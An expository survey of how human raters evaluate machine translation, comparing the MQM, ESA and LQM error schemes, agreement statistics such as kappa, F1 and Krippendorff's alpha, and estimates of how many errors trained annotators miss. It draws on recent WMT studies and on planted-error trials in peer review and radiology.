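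The rater chooses the score instead of calculating it with a formula. Kocmi and colleagues expected the score to be more accurate if raters marked the errors first, because they could see their marks when deciding. They also wanted to avoid a flaw in the MQM formula, which ignores text length. If a text with two major errors is repeated, the penalty doubles from 10 to 20, although the translation is no worse.

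Because ESA drops the categories, its data can show that a system makes many major errors, but not whether they are omissions or wrong terms, unless someone classifies the marks later. However, evaluators using ESA can hire translators or bilingual speakers instead of raters trained in MQM, who cost Kocmi and colleagues twice as much per hour.

To validate ESA, Kocmi and colleagues used English–German translations from WMT's 2023 evaluation, produced by 12 systems and one human translator. They took an earlier, high-quality MQM campaign as the standard and measured how often ESA ranked pairs of translators in the same order. ESA matched the standard on 94.9 per cent of the 78 possible pairs, the same rate as a new MQM run they organised. ESA raters typically needed 34 seconds per segment, while MQM raters needed 49.

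This is good evidence that ESA can replace MQM for ranking systems, at least in one language pair, but weaker evidence that ESA raters notice the same errors. As an attention check, the researchers replaced parts of some translations with random words, such as "squirrels tense" at the end of a sentence about a postponed meeting. ESA raters highlighted the damage in 56 per cent of cases and MQM raters in 76 per cent, but ESA raters gave the damaged version a lower score more often (86 against 78 per cent). Some ESA raters apparently noticed a problem and lowered the score without marking where it was, so anyone who counts only marks will record these cases as misses.

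Because ESA raters both mark errors and give scores, Kocmi and colleagues could also calculate which weight for major errors would best reproduce the raters' own scores. It was 4.8, very close to Freitag and colleagues' 5. Training may partly explain the match, since the tutorial had raters take 20 points off for one minor error and 80 for one major error.

Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, show raters several translations of the same document side by side, expecting that finding a mistake in one would help them find mistakes in the others. When professional translators rated English-to-Japanese translations, showing three at once cut the time per segment from 78 to 54 seconds and made the scores somewhat more consistent. Raters also marked fewer errors, an average of 1.5 per segment compared with 1.9 when they saw one translation at a time. Raters may have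 made fewer false alarms, but the counts give no sign that the side-by-side view exposed errors they would otherwise have missed.

### LQM and the problem of "mistranslation"

Magdy, Alwajih and colleagues (2026), in *LQM*, wanted a more detailed diagnosis of errors. When they applied MQM to translations between English and seven Arabic dialects, their annotators labelled 60 per cent of the 6,113 errors as mistranslation. The annotators used this category for anything that fitted nowhere else, including missed proverbs and answers in the wrong dialect.

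Their scheme, Linguistically Motivated Multidimensional Quality Metrics (LQM), sorts errors by the level of language at which the translation fails:

| Level | Example of an error |
|---|---|
| Sociolinguistics | Standard Arabic where the user asked for Emirati |
| Pragmatics | A polite request becomes a command |
| Semantics | A word takes the wrong one of its meanings |
| Morphosyntax | A verb has the wrong tense |
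| Orthography | A typing error |
| Graphetics | Garbled characters |

Annotators can use a lightweight version of the error scheme with broad error types or a diagnostic version with specific ones. The semantic level has three parts, which cover the meaning of words, propositions and connected text. The propositional part covers whatever makes a sentence true or false, including omissions and additions. It also has a separate label for hallucination, meaning content with no basis in the source.

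Sorting the same errors under both schemes shows that many "mistranslations" do not change the meaning. The counts match exactly, and they imply that 1,443 of the 3,673 mistranslations (39 per cent) used the wrong dialect, or standard Arabic instead of a dialect. Such a sentence may sound wrong to its readers, but it usually means the same as the source. The share would be smaller for languages whose dialects vary less, but an MQM accuracy score is still not a count of meaning changes, even if the raters catch every error.

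LQM restores the critical level and divides the penalty by the length of the translation:

LQM score = 100 × (1 − penalty points ÷ number of words), with a minimum of 0

Each minor error subtracts 1 point, each major error 5 and each critical error 25, and punctuation errors carry the same weights as other errors. If the German drug sentence is 12 words long, its three errors subtract 7 points and it scores 42. A rater who misses the mistranslation gives it 83. Dividing the points by length fixes the defect that Kocmi and colleagues found in MQM, but it penalizes short segments heavily, because one critical error reduces the score of any translation of 25 words or fewer to zero. Magdy and colleagues checked short, medium and long segments separately and found that the systems ranked in broadly the same order.

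Two outside linguists who reviewed LQM thought it sound but found some boundaries between the semantic, pragmatic and sociolinguistic levels unclear. Magdy and colleagues then revised those boundaries, but annotators still agreed less often on an error's exact type than on its broad category.

### What a typology cannot do

A list of error categories can direct a rater's attention. A rater who sees "omission" on the list has a reason to check the source for missing content. But raters choose a category only after they have highlighted something, so the list cannot help them with an error they never suspected.

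The number of errors raters mark depends heavily on who they are, even when the procedure stays the same. In Kocmi and colleagues' study, the new group of MQM raters marked 0.53 errors per segment, while raters in the earlier MQM campaign had marked 3.37 in the same translations. Popov and colleagues found a similar gap with ESA in a set of English–Russian translations. WMT's raters had marked 0.65 errors per segment, while Popov and colleagues' in-house evaluators, whose English was verified, marked 3.34. Their professional translators, working with the shorter category list, marked 4.66.

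Raters who mark more errors may also raise more false alarms, and these groups differed in more than skill. WMT's raters spent a median of 34 seconds on a segment, the in-house evaluators about two and a half minutes, and the professionals more than six minutes. The in-house evaluators also had extra examples of major and minor errors. Still, false alarms alone seem unlikely to explain a fivefold difference, and the faster raters probably missed many errors.

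Omissions are hard to mark by highlighting because the output contains no wrong words to highlight. Freitag and colleagues' raters mark the missing words in the source. ESA raters click on a "[MISSING]" tag after the translation, which Kocmi and colleagues chose so that the procedure would also work for audio and video. The tag does not record what is missing. If one rater notices that the age limit is gone and another notices that "may" is gone, both click on the same tag and appear to agree about a single error. In Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, professional translators marked the faulty words in the translation and, where applicable, the matching words in the source. This avoids the ambiguity but takes more work. All of these methods require the rater to read the source closely enough to notice that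 something is missing from the translation.

Raters also have to judge how severe an error is. A rater who notices that "may reduce" has become "reduces", but considers it a small loss of nuance, marks a minor error and gives the German sentence 2.1 points. That score is closer to the 1.1 from the rater who missed the change than to the 6.1 from the rater who called it major.

Finer severity scales show how many errors lie near the line between minor and major. Popov and colleagues' professionals graded severity from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted grades 2 and 3 as minor and grades 4 and 5 as major. Just over a quarter of the errors had grade 3. Counting those as major would raise the average penalty from about 11 points per segment to about 16, even though the marked errors would be the same. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes WMT's current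 guidelines, which use four grades and place the line between errors that leave the message mostly clear and errors that mislead the reader.

Whether a change misleads the reader depends on what the reader needs the text for. Thellmann and colleagues studied machine-translated exam questions that developers use to test language models. In one Danish question about stopping a vehicle, "shorter distance" had become "shorter time". A rater might reasonably call this error minor in a news report about brakes, but in the exam it changed the question, and a model that had answered the English version correctly got the Danish one wrong.

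## How far trained annotators agree

Professional translators who check the same translation against its source usually list different errors. Researchers summarise the translators' agreement as a single number, but they use several formulas, and the same two raters can score 0.90 with one and 0.44 with another.

### Counting agreement

In a hypothetical test, raters A and B each read the same 1,000 translated segments. Each flags 100 as containing an error, but only 50 segments appear in both sets.

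| | B flags | B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| A passes | 50 | 850 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Raw agreement is the share of segments on which both raters gave the same verdict, here (50 + 850) ÷ 1,000, or 90 per cent. Yet B passed half of the segments in which A saw an error. The figure is high because 850 of the 900 agreements are on segments that neither rater flagged.

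Raw agreement is more misleading when errors are rarer. If A and B each flagged ten of 1,000 segments and had none in common, their raw agreement would still be 98 per cent. Artstein and Poesio describe a task where 95 per cent of items belong to one category. Two raters who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree 90.5 per cent of the time, so a pair with 90 per cent agreement is doing slightly worse than chance.

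Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Ao − Ae) ÷ (1 − Ae)

Ao is the raw agreement, and Ae is the agreement expected if each rater had flagged as many segments as they actually did, but at random. In the table, both raters would flag a segment by chance with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and both would pass it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so Ae is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, which means the raters achieved 44 per cent of the possible agreement beyond chance. In the example with ten flags each and none in common, kappa is just below zero.

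A further measure, F1, ignores the segments that both raters passed:

F1 = 2 × shared flags ÷ (A's flags + B's flags)

For the table, this is 2 × 50 ÷ 200, or 0.50. The closeness to kappa is no accident. If both raters flag the same number of segments, Artstein and Poesio's algebra gives

κ = F1 − e ÷ (1 − f)

where e is the share of all segments that A flags and B passes, and f is the share that A flags in total. In the table, that is 0.50 − 0.05 ÷ 0.90, or 0.44 again. As errors become rarer, the subtracted term shrinks towards nothing, and both measures come down to how often one rater's flags reappear among the other's.

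F1 suits errors marked in running text because it doesn't require a count of the places that nobody marked. But it doesn't correct for chance, and raters who highlight long stretches of a short sentence will sometimes overlap by accident.

Kappa and F1 treat every disagreement alike, which is a poor fit for scores. Krippendorff's alpha can take the size of a disagreement into account:

α = 1 − Do ÷ De

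Do is the observed disagreement, and De is the disagreement expected if the same scores were distributed randomly among the segments. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) shows how to calculate alpha for any number of raters, for categories as well as numbers, and when some ratings are missing. For yes-or-no verdicts like those in the table, alpha is nearly identical to kappa. For numerical scores, the difference between two scores is usually squared, so large differences count far more than small ones.

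Suppose rater A gives four segments 0, 1, 5 and 6 penalty points under MQM, where a minor error counts for 1 point and a major error for 5. Rater B gives the first three segments the same scores but overlooks the major error in the last one and gives it 1. The average squared difference between their scores is 25 ÷ 4, or 6.25. The average squared difference between all possible pairs of the eight scores is about 12.5, so alpha is 1 − 6.25 ÷ 12.5, or 0.50. If B had instead overlooked the minor error in that segment and given it 5, alpha would be 0.98. Alpha for MQM scores therefore mostly measures agreement about major errors.

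### When two marks count as the same

For marks in running text, the result also depends on what counts as a shared mark. Thellmann and colleagues call this kind of task "unitizing", because raters decide where each error begins and ends as well as whether there is one. Suppose two raters check the translation that turned "may reduce the risk" into "reduces the risk". A highlights "reduces" and calls it a major error, while B highlights "reduces the risk" and calls it minor. Shown in English for convenience, their marks compare as follows:

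| Rule | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact span | Same first and last character | No match |
| Span overlap | At least one shared character | Match |
| Character overlap | Counts the shared characters | F1 of 0.61 |
| Overlap with severity | At least one shared character and the same severity | No match |

Both raters noticed the change, but only the overlap rule gives them full credit for it. Thellmann and colleagues use a stricter version of the rule, in which the shared part must cover at least 80 per cent of the shorter mark. A and B would also pass the stricter version.

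### Agreement in recent translation data

*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) applied these measures to three collections of marked errors. It measured how well human raters agreed with each other to help determine whether language models could replace them.

- The first collection comes from WMT's 2023 evaluation. Raters used MQM on translations from English to German and from Chinese to English, and three independent rounds of raters marked every segment.
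- The second is Apple's own set of web pages in 70 language pairs, which two rounds of professional annotators marked with a version of MQM.
- The third comes from WMT's 2025 evaluation, in which raters used ESA, the simpler procedure without error categories. It covers 14 language pairs and five kinds of text, including news, literature and social media.

The segments are long, with the English ones in the first collection averaging 144 words, several times the length of a typical sentence. The table gives the F1 between human raters.

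| What had to match | WMT 2023 (MQM) | Web pages (MQM) | WMT 2025 (ESA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any overlapping mark | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Characters marked | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Overlapping mark, both major | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Overlapping mark, both minor | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Omission or missing content | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.29 | no category |
| Addition | 0.26 | 0.18 | no category |
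| Segment without errors | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.47 |

The first row uses the most generous rule, which counts two marks as a match if they share at least one character, even if the raters disagree about the type and severity of the error. Roughly half of the marks in the best collection still don't overlap with any of the other rater's marks. Agreement is even lower for rare categories, such as wrong or inconsistent terminology, where it is below 0.10 in the 2023 data.

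The last row is perhaps the most surprising. When one MQM rater found no errors in a segment, another usually did. Almaghout and colleagues attribute this to the length of the segments and to minor errors. Several paragraphs of nearly perfect translation almost always contain some small flaw that one rater will mark and another won't.

Annotators agree little better on scores than on marks. Researchers commonly treat an alpha of 0.667 as the lowest value that supports even tentative conclusions. In the 2023 data, agreement on MQM scores is well below that for both language pairs. Only a few of the 70 pairs in the web collection reach it, including Russian to English and Chinese to English. For English to Hindi and English to Thai, alpha is negative or close to zero, so one rater's score for a segment is almost no help in predicting the other's.

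Agreement in the web collection is lowest for language pairs that do not include English. Almaghout and colleagues suspect problems with the raters' expertise or training, and describe these pairs as mostly low-resource, meaning little data exists for them. But the pairs include German to French and Japanese to Korean, so the languages themselves are not obscure. It may be harder to find good raters for pairs that few people translate professionally.

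### Agreement on gross faults

English to Egyptian Arabic is the exception in the 2025 data, with alpha between human raters above 0.90 in every kind of text. Almaghout and colleagues looked at a sample and traced the high agreement to a scoring rule rather than to unusually careful rating. Raters were instructed to give zero to any translation written in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, instead of Egyptian. About 60 per cent of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, and raters consistently gave them zero.

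Alpha compares the disagreement between raters with the spread of all the scores, and a large block of zeros greatly widens that spread. Suppose two raters both give zero to 60 out of 100 translations. On each of the other 40, one rater gives 75 and the other gives 85, and they alternate as the stricter rater. Alpha is 0.99, even though they never give the same score to a translation in the right variety.

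Alpha can therefore be high even when raters do not agree at all on small differences in quality. The Egyptian result shows that trained raters agree when an entire text is wrong in a way any native speaker can see, but not whether they would agree about a small change such as a dropped "may".

### Comparing models with people

Almaghout and colleagues gave the same tasks to Gemini 2.5 Flash and three open-weight models: GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Each model received an adapted version of the human raters' guidelines. To compare a model with people, the researchers replaced one round of human marks at a time with the model's and recalculated the agreement.

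On the 2023 data, the models' marks overlapped with human marks at an F1 of 0.39 to 0.44, not far below the 0.51 between humans. For major errors, three of the four models scored 0.41 to 0.43, close to the human figure. For minor errors, all four scored 0.12 to 0.17, compared with 0.33 between humans. The models also gave high scores to the accurate translations in the wrong kind of Arabic, although their instructions were to give zero.

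For overall scores in the web collection, Gemini agreed with the human raters significantly better than they agreed with each other in 25 of the 70 language pairs, and significantly worse in seven. Twenty of the 25 are pairs without English, where human agreement is weakest and therefore easiest to exceed. Almaghout and colleagues warn against treating such a result as evidence that the model could replace the raters. On the ESA scores, where people agreed better, Gemini agreed with the raters better than they agreed with each other in eight of 44 combinations of language pair and text type, and worse in 20.

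None of the four models was among the strongest available in 2026, and the researchers ran the open ones with reasoning switched off or set low, so these figures are a poor guide to what the best models can do. The comparison is more useful for checking the human raters. For Hindi and Thai, Gemini agreed much better with one round of raters than with the other, which suggests that something went wrong in one of the rounds.

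### How much agreement is enough

Almaghout and colleagues themselves say that nobody has established what level of alpha to expect for detailed translation marking, and that the 0.667 threshold may be unrealistic for such a difficult and subjective task.

The history of the threshold supports them. Artstein and Poesio trace it to content analysis, where researchers sort texts into categories. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, proposed 0.667 as a lower limit in 1980, in terms they call "highly tentative and cautious", and later considered 0.8 the minimum for serious purposes. Many medical researchers accept kappas above 0.4. The agreement between the two raters in the 1,000-segment table would be adequate by that medical convention but too low for content analysis.

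Low agreement has been normal in this field for years. *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (2024) reports agreement for ten sets of MQM annotations, two of them from WMT. Kappa for segments averages 0.32, and alpha for the marked spans averages 0.56. The two WMT sets, both English to German, have kappas of only 0.21 and 0.23.

This matters less when the marks are used to rank translation systems than when they are used to check whether a particular sentence is right. Rankings average over hundreds of segments, so many individual disagreements cancel out. This is how the ESA and MQM campaigns described earlier could rank almost all pairs of systems in the same order while their raters often marked different things. Someone checking one sentence gets no benefit from averaging, and a lower threshold would make the figures look better without making any single judgement more trustworthy.

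### Where the disagreement lies

Agreement usually falls as the question becomes more detailed. In *Evaluation of Chinese-English Machine Translation of Emotion-Loaded Microblog Texts* (2023), kappa was 0.67 for whether a translation contained an error, 0.51 for the type of error and 0.37 for its severity. One post used a slang expression that means "scared me to death" but literally mentions a baby, and the system translated it as "Scared the baby to death". Both annotators marked the error, but one called it minor and the other major.

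Magdy and colleagues found something similar in 377 Arabic translations with two sets of LQM marks:

| What had to match | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping mark | 0.82 | |
| Characters marked | 0.76 | |
| Exact boundaries | 0.44 | |
| Broad category | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Severity | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Exact type of error | 0.48 | |
| Span, type and severity together | 0.39 | |

Here the annotators mostly found the same problem areas but drew different boundaries around them and gave them different labels. An overlap of 0.82 is far higher than any in Almaghout and colleagues' data, and at first sight it suggests that trained raters notice much the same errors.

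There are reasons to discount this agreement. Artstein and Poesio explain that agreement is informative only if raters work independently, but Magdy and colleagues had pairs of annotators settle about 40 per cent of the data in live sessions until they fully agreed. If the 377 items include any from those sessions, the figures are too high. (They can't all come from those sessions, since the boundaries of the marks often differ.) Two thirds of the translations also had 22 words or fewer, so the positions of the marks could differ much less than in a segment of 144 words. And about a quarter of all marked errors concerned the wrong dialect or register, which a native speaker can hardly overlook.

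### Missed errors or differences of judgement

It would be wrong to conclude that raters fail to see half of the errors. A good deal of disagreement is legitimate, as Popović (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, argues from a close look at individual cases. The study used English product reviews that five systems had translated into Croatian or Serbian. Evaluators highlighted whatever changed the meaning of the source, without choosing a category. Popović then worked out the linguistic cause of each error and calculated how far two evaluators had marked the same words, with a formula equivalent to F1. The overall overlap was 59 per cent, but it varied widely with the cause:

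| Cause of the error | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Mistranslated word | 84% |
| Untranslated word | 84% |
| Ambiguous word | 75% |
| Negation | 63% |
| Omission | 35% |
| No identifiable cause | 20% |

The last row accounts for about a quarter of all the marked words. It consists mostly of personal preferences in style, along with correct words that an evaluator highlighted together with a nearby error. In one review, a system translated the name of the game *Last Night on Earth* but kept its English abbreviation, LNOE. One evaluator thought the name should have stayed in English and marked the translation, while the other wanted a translation throughout and marked the abbreviation. Both had noticed the same inconsistency, but they had no marked words in common.

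Popović attributes disagreements about negation to raters having different corrections in mind. A faulty negative sentence can often be repaired in more than one place, and each evaluator marks the words that their own version would replace. Disagreements about omissions came partly from the instructions. When half a sentence was missing, one evaluator inserted five markers for the missing words and the other inserted one. Popović thinks clearer instructions would fix much of this, but that disagreements about negation and rephrasing are subjective and will never go away entirely.

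Raters can also disagree about whether to attribute an error to the source text or the translation. Thellmann and colleagues found an English exam question that said "terrestrial plants" where the author evidently meant "planets". The German translation reproduced the mistake. A rater could reasonably mark that as an error or leave it unmarked.

So part of the disagreement comes from boundaries, severity and taste. Does any remain once these are removed?

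Boundaries are the easiest explanation to test. In Magdy and colleagues' data, agreement rises from 0.44 to 0.82 when any overlap counts as a match, rather than only exact boundaries, so boundaries explain most of the disagreement there. *Quantitative Fine-Grained Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems* (2018) gives a Croatian example in which annotators saw the same word-order error but highlighted different words. But the 0.51 agreement in the WMT data already counts one shared character as a match, so boundaries can explain the remaining disagreement only where two raters marked entirely separate words for the same problem, as with the LNOE review.

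Severity is harder to judge. Agreement is higher for major errors than for minor ones in both WMT collections (0.45 against 0.33, and 0.32 against 0.23), but lower in the web collection (0.20 against 0.27). The web result is unexpected if raters differ mainly in taste, because they should then disagree about minor errors and agree about major ones, which are supposed to mislead the reader.

The F1 scores in these rows depend on both noticing an error and grading it the same way, which may explain the reversal. Two raters could mark the same 100 errors and each call 20 of them major, but agree on only eight of those 20. Their F1 would be 0.40 for major errors and 0.85 for minor ones, although neither missed an error the other saw. Disagreement over grades always lowers F1 more for the rarer grade. Major errors were also rarer in the WMT data, yet agreement on them was higher, so raters there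 probably agreed more often in noticing serious errors than trivial ones. Still, a major F1 of 0.45 means that in many cases one rater saw a misleading change of meaning where the other saw a small flaw or nothing.

Disagreement about missing content is the hardest kind to explain as a difference of opinion, and many raters probably did not notice that anything was missing. ESA has a single tag for missing content, so raters who notice different gaps click the same tag. That should inflate agreement, yet the F1 is only 0.20. Some raters may have highlighted the words around the gap instead, as one of Popović's evaluators did, and some may have thought the missing words unimportant.

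An F1 of about 0.50 can also arise in different ways. Two raters may mark 20 errors each and share ten, or one may mark 30 and the other ten, all of them among the 30. In the second case, the rater with fewer marks either notices fewer errors or has a higher threshold for reporting them. This case is probably common, because the number of marks varies so much between groups of raters.

Training and discussion help annotators agree. In *Fine-grained Human Evaluation of Transformer and Recurrent Approaches to Neural Machine Translation* (2020), two annotators of English-to-Chinese translations reached a kappa of 0.27 on a trial set, discussed their disagreements, and then reached 0.44 on the main set. The increase could mean that they learned to notice errors they had been missing, or that they settled on a common view of what was worth marking. The study also suggests that as systems improve,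 their remaining errors become subtler and harder to detect. If so, missed errors would account for a growing share of the disagreement.

Agreement figures alone cannot show how reliably raters notice subtle changes in meaning, because a rater who misses a dropped "may" and one who notices it but thinks it harmless both leave it unmarked. To distinguish the two, someone has to show the rater another person's mark and ask whether it is an error.

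## How many errors trained annotators miss

Calculating the share of errors that raters catch requires a complete list of the errors, which nobody has for real translations. Researchers can estimate the share by having someone revise the raters' marks, by using the overlap between two raters' marks to estimate how many errors both missed, or by planting errors and counting how many the raters report.

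### Revising the marks

In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) let professional translators delete, change or add to an existing set of MQM error marks. The translators, who regularly do this kind of marking, worked on news translations from WMT's 2023 evaluation. Three of them first marked each document from scratch. One then revised their own marks, while the other two revised each other's. Two of the three also revised a language model's marks. The researchers did not tell them whose marks they were revising.

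For every 100 marks in the first set, the translators made these changes on average:

| Whose marks | Languages | Deleted | Changed | Kept | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | Chinese–English | 11 | 8 | 81 | 30 |
| Their own | English–German | 10 | 6 | 83 | 41 |
| A colleague's | Chinese–English | 25 | 13 | 62 | 59 |
| A colleague's | English–German | 21 | 12 | 67 | 55 |
| A model's | Chinese–English | 29 | 23 | 48 | 174 |
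| A model's | English–German | 25 | 28 | 48 | 202 |

When translators revised their own marks, they removed about a tenth and added 30 or 41 per cent. Some additions may be quibbles, but most were presumably errors the translator had overlooked. Differences in taste between people can't explain the changes, because the same person was applying the same instructions to the same text.

Treating the revised list as complete gives a first estimate of the share of errors annotators catch. In Chinese–English, translators revising their own marks kept 89 of every 100 and added 30, so their first pass had found 89 of 119 errors, or 75 per cent. The same calculation gives 69 per cent for English–German. When a colleague revises the marks instead, the estimates drop to 56 and 59 per cent. All four estimates are too high if the second pass also missed errors, and too low if some of the additions were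 wrong. The second problem looks smaller, because even if a quarter of the translators' additions to their own marks were wrong, the first two estimates would rise only to 80 and 74 per cent.

When translators revised a colleague's marks, they kept 75 per cent (Chinese–English) and 79 per cent (English–German) of them, with or without changes. The overlap of 0.51 that Almaghout and colleagues measured in data from the same evaluation suggests that the translators had already made about half of the colleague's marks themselves. If they kept nine in ten of those, as they did with their own marks, they accepted 60 to 70 per cent of the rest. On this rough calculation, most marks made by only one translator are errors that the other overlooked rather than differences of judgement.

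However, translators accepted some marks out of deference. To measure this, Riley and colleagues added false marks to one document in each language pair. For each false mark, they chose one or two words that none of the three translators had marked and labelled them a major error of a random category. They mixed these with the marks of the rater who had marked the most errors. Translators left 13 per cent of the false marks unchanged in Chinese–English and 25 per cent in English–German, and edited another 4 to 5 per cent without deleting them.

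A few trusting raters account for many of the planted false marks left unchanged. The median rater left 9 per cent in Chinese–English and 13.5 per cent in English–German, but one English–German rater left 79 per cent. If translators accept a colleague's mistaken marks as often as they accepted the planted ones, the share of one-sided marks that were real oversights falls to a little over half. A colleague's mistakes are probably more believable than random ones, so the share could be even lower.

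To test whether revision made the marks better or only more numerous, Riley and colleagues checked whether two sets of marks from different people agreed more afterwards, since they had no true list of errors to compare them with. In one set, raters had revised their own marks, and in the other, a colleague's. The overlap in marked characters, with half credit when the severities differed, rose from 0.31 to 0.36 in Chinese–English and from 0.32 to 0.39 in English–German. Raters who mark more text will overlap more by chance, which may account for part of the rise. But agreement on which of two translations of a segment was better, or that they were equally good, also rose, from 53 to 57 per cent in Chinese–English and from 57 to 66 per cent in English–German.

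Annotators who check a text a second time find some of the errors they missed, but agreement between them is still low.

Translators starting from scratch marked 2.7 times as many errors as the two models, one based on GPT-4 and the other on Gemini 1.0 Pro. When translators revised the models' marks, every 100 marks became 245 in Chinese–English and 277 in English–German. That is about as many as they would have marked on their own, so the models' marks did not noticeably help them find more errors in total. Starting from a model's marks did bring the translators' work closer to the twice-checked human marks, and it took slightly less time than starting from scratch.

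### Estimating what neither rater found

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, tagging them, releasing them and fishing again. The smaller the share of tagged fish in the second catch, the more fish there must be. The same reasoning works for errors. Suppose rater A finds a errors, rater B finds b, and m of them are the same. If B is as likely to find an error that A found as any other error, then B's share of A's errors is also B's share of all N errors:

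m ÷ a = b ÷ N, and therefore N = ab ÷ m

In the earlier table of 1,000 segments, A and B each flagged 100, including 50 that both flagged. The estimated number of faulty segments is 100 × 100 ÷ 50, or 200, so each rater found half of them. Together they flagged 150 different segments, so neither rater flagged the other 50.

When two raters mark the same number of errors, the estimated hit rate equals F1. The F1 overlap of 0.51 in the 2023 data would therefore mean that each translator found about half of the errors, slightly below the estimates from a colleague's revision.

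The formula assumes that every flag is correct. Suppose 30 of each rater's 100 flags are false alarms, and that none of these coincide. Each rater then has 70 correct flags, 50 of them shared, which gives a total of 98 faulty segments and a hit rate of 71 per cent. The number of faulty segments missed by both raters falls to eight, from 50 in the original calculation. False alarms that raters don't share therefore make the estimated hit rate much too low.

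It also assumes that the raters work independently and that all errors are equally easy to find. Neither is likely for subtle meaning changes. Suppose there are 250 faulty segments, 125 with obvious errors that each rater catches 60 per cent of the time and 125 with subtle ones that each catches 20 per cent of the time. Each rater flags 75 + 25 = 100 segments, and both flag the same 45 obvious ones and five subtle ones, 50 in all. These counts match the first example, but the two raters together miss 100 faulty segments, and the hit rate for subtle errors is 20 per cent instead of 50.

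The formula can also overestimate the number of errors. If one rater concentrates on numbers and the other on grammar, they share few marks, which makes the estimate too high. A generous rule for matching marks lowers the estimate, because it counts two different complaints about the same phrase as one shared error and so raises m.

For subtle meaning changes, the most worrying of these problems is that some errors are harder to notice than others. Errors that nearly all raters miss almost never appear in the overlap, so the estimate mainly describes the errors that raters are fairly good at finding.

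Popov and colleagues report the overlap between the errors marked by the three groups of raters compared earlier. Their in-house evaluators marked 52 per cent of the errors that the slower professional translators marked, and the professionals marked 65 per cent of the errors that the in-house evaluators marked. Under the formula's assumptions, the in-house evaluators therefore caught 52 per cent of all errors and the professionals 65 per cent. This implies between 6.4 and 7.2 errors per segment, of which the professionals marked 4.66.

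By these figures, even professionals working without time pressure missed about a third of the errors. But many of the missed errors may have been matters of style. The professionals marked 3.0 errors of form per segment and only 1.6 errors of meaning, and the overlap figures do not separate the two. When Popov and colleagues had three in-house evaluators mark every segment, the average overlap between any two of them was 59 per cent.

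WMT's own raters, the fastest of the three groups, found 21 per cent of the errors that the professionals marked. This published figure overstates their coverage, partly because it counts a segment as fully covered when the professionals marked nothing in it. WMT's raters made 0.65 marks per segment and the professionals made 4.66, so they could have matched at most 14 per cent of the professionals' marks. The comparison also assumes that the professionals were right, but many of their extra marks would have to be mistaken for WMT's raters to have found half of the real errors.

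### Planted errors in scientific papers

The largest trials with planted errors come from scientific peer review, in which experts read a plausible text with no correct version beside it.

In 1998 Godlee and colleagues took a paper that the medical journal BMJ was about to publish, inserted eight errors and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied found two errors on average. Nobody found more than five, and 16 per cent found none.

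In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) tested 607 BMJ reviewers on three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. Reviewers found on average 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the major errors, or 29 to 33 per cent. Two groups had training between papers, either face to face or from a self-taught package, but it made little difference. A Cochrane review of ten studies on reviewer training concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

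These rates probably understate what the reviewers noticed. Reviewers were judging whether the paper deserved publication, and someone who has found two fatal flaws has little reason to list the other seven. More than 60 per cent of those who rejected the paper mentioned its biased randomisation (patients had not been assigned to treatments fairly), compared with fewer than 40 per cent of those who did not reject it. Finding the flaw may have led reviewers to reject the paper, or those who had already decided to reject it may have listed their reasons more thoroughly.

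The BMJ's reviewers might have found more errors if they had been asked to look for them. In *FLAWS*, a test of how well models find errors in papers, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work in which GPT-4 found more flaws when the prompt asked for errors than when it asked for a general review. They note a similar pattern in people, who can judge each criterion less well when they have to assess several at once. Someone who rates a chat answer for helpfulness, tone and accuracy at the same time has a task more like that of the BMJ's reviewers than that of a translator using an error-marking tool.

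### Planted errors in medical reports

Radiology reports more closely resemble a source paired with a summary. A report describes what the scan shows under "findings", then sums up the diagnosis under "impression". Many planted errors make the impression contradict the findings. For example, the findings may describe a bone fragment beside the left little finger, while the impression places it beside the right one.

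Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, had 12 radiologists in China check 100 emergency reports without help from a model. Half of the reports contained planted errors, 64 in all. Four of the radiologists were senior, four were mid-level specialists (attendings) and four were still in training (residents). Pooling each group's results gives these hit rates:

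| Planted error | Number | Seniors | Attendings | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 12 | 75% | 67% | 44% |
| Inserted or substituted words | 8 | 88% | 59% | 41% |
| Spelling | 14 | 77% | 64% | 54% |
| Wrong side | 18 | 88% | 75% | 57% |
| Other (dates, units, numbering, punctuation) | 12 | 77% | 65% | 23% |
| All | 64 | 81% | 68% | 45% |

Experience clearly matters, and the false alarm rates suggest that it makes readers better at detecting errors, not just more willing to report them. Seniors and residents each raised false alarms in 2 to 5 per cent of the reports, compared with 4 to 8 per cent for attendings, but the residents missed more than half of the errors. Telling residents to report more freely would probably not have closed the gap with seniors.

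The differences between kinds of error are less certain because each rate is based on only eight to 18 errors. All three groups did comparatively well on errors that swapped left and right. The residents scored low on "other" errors, a category that includes wrong units, such as changing the size of a liver lesion from "1.2 cm" to "1.2 mm".

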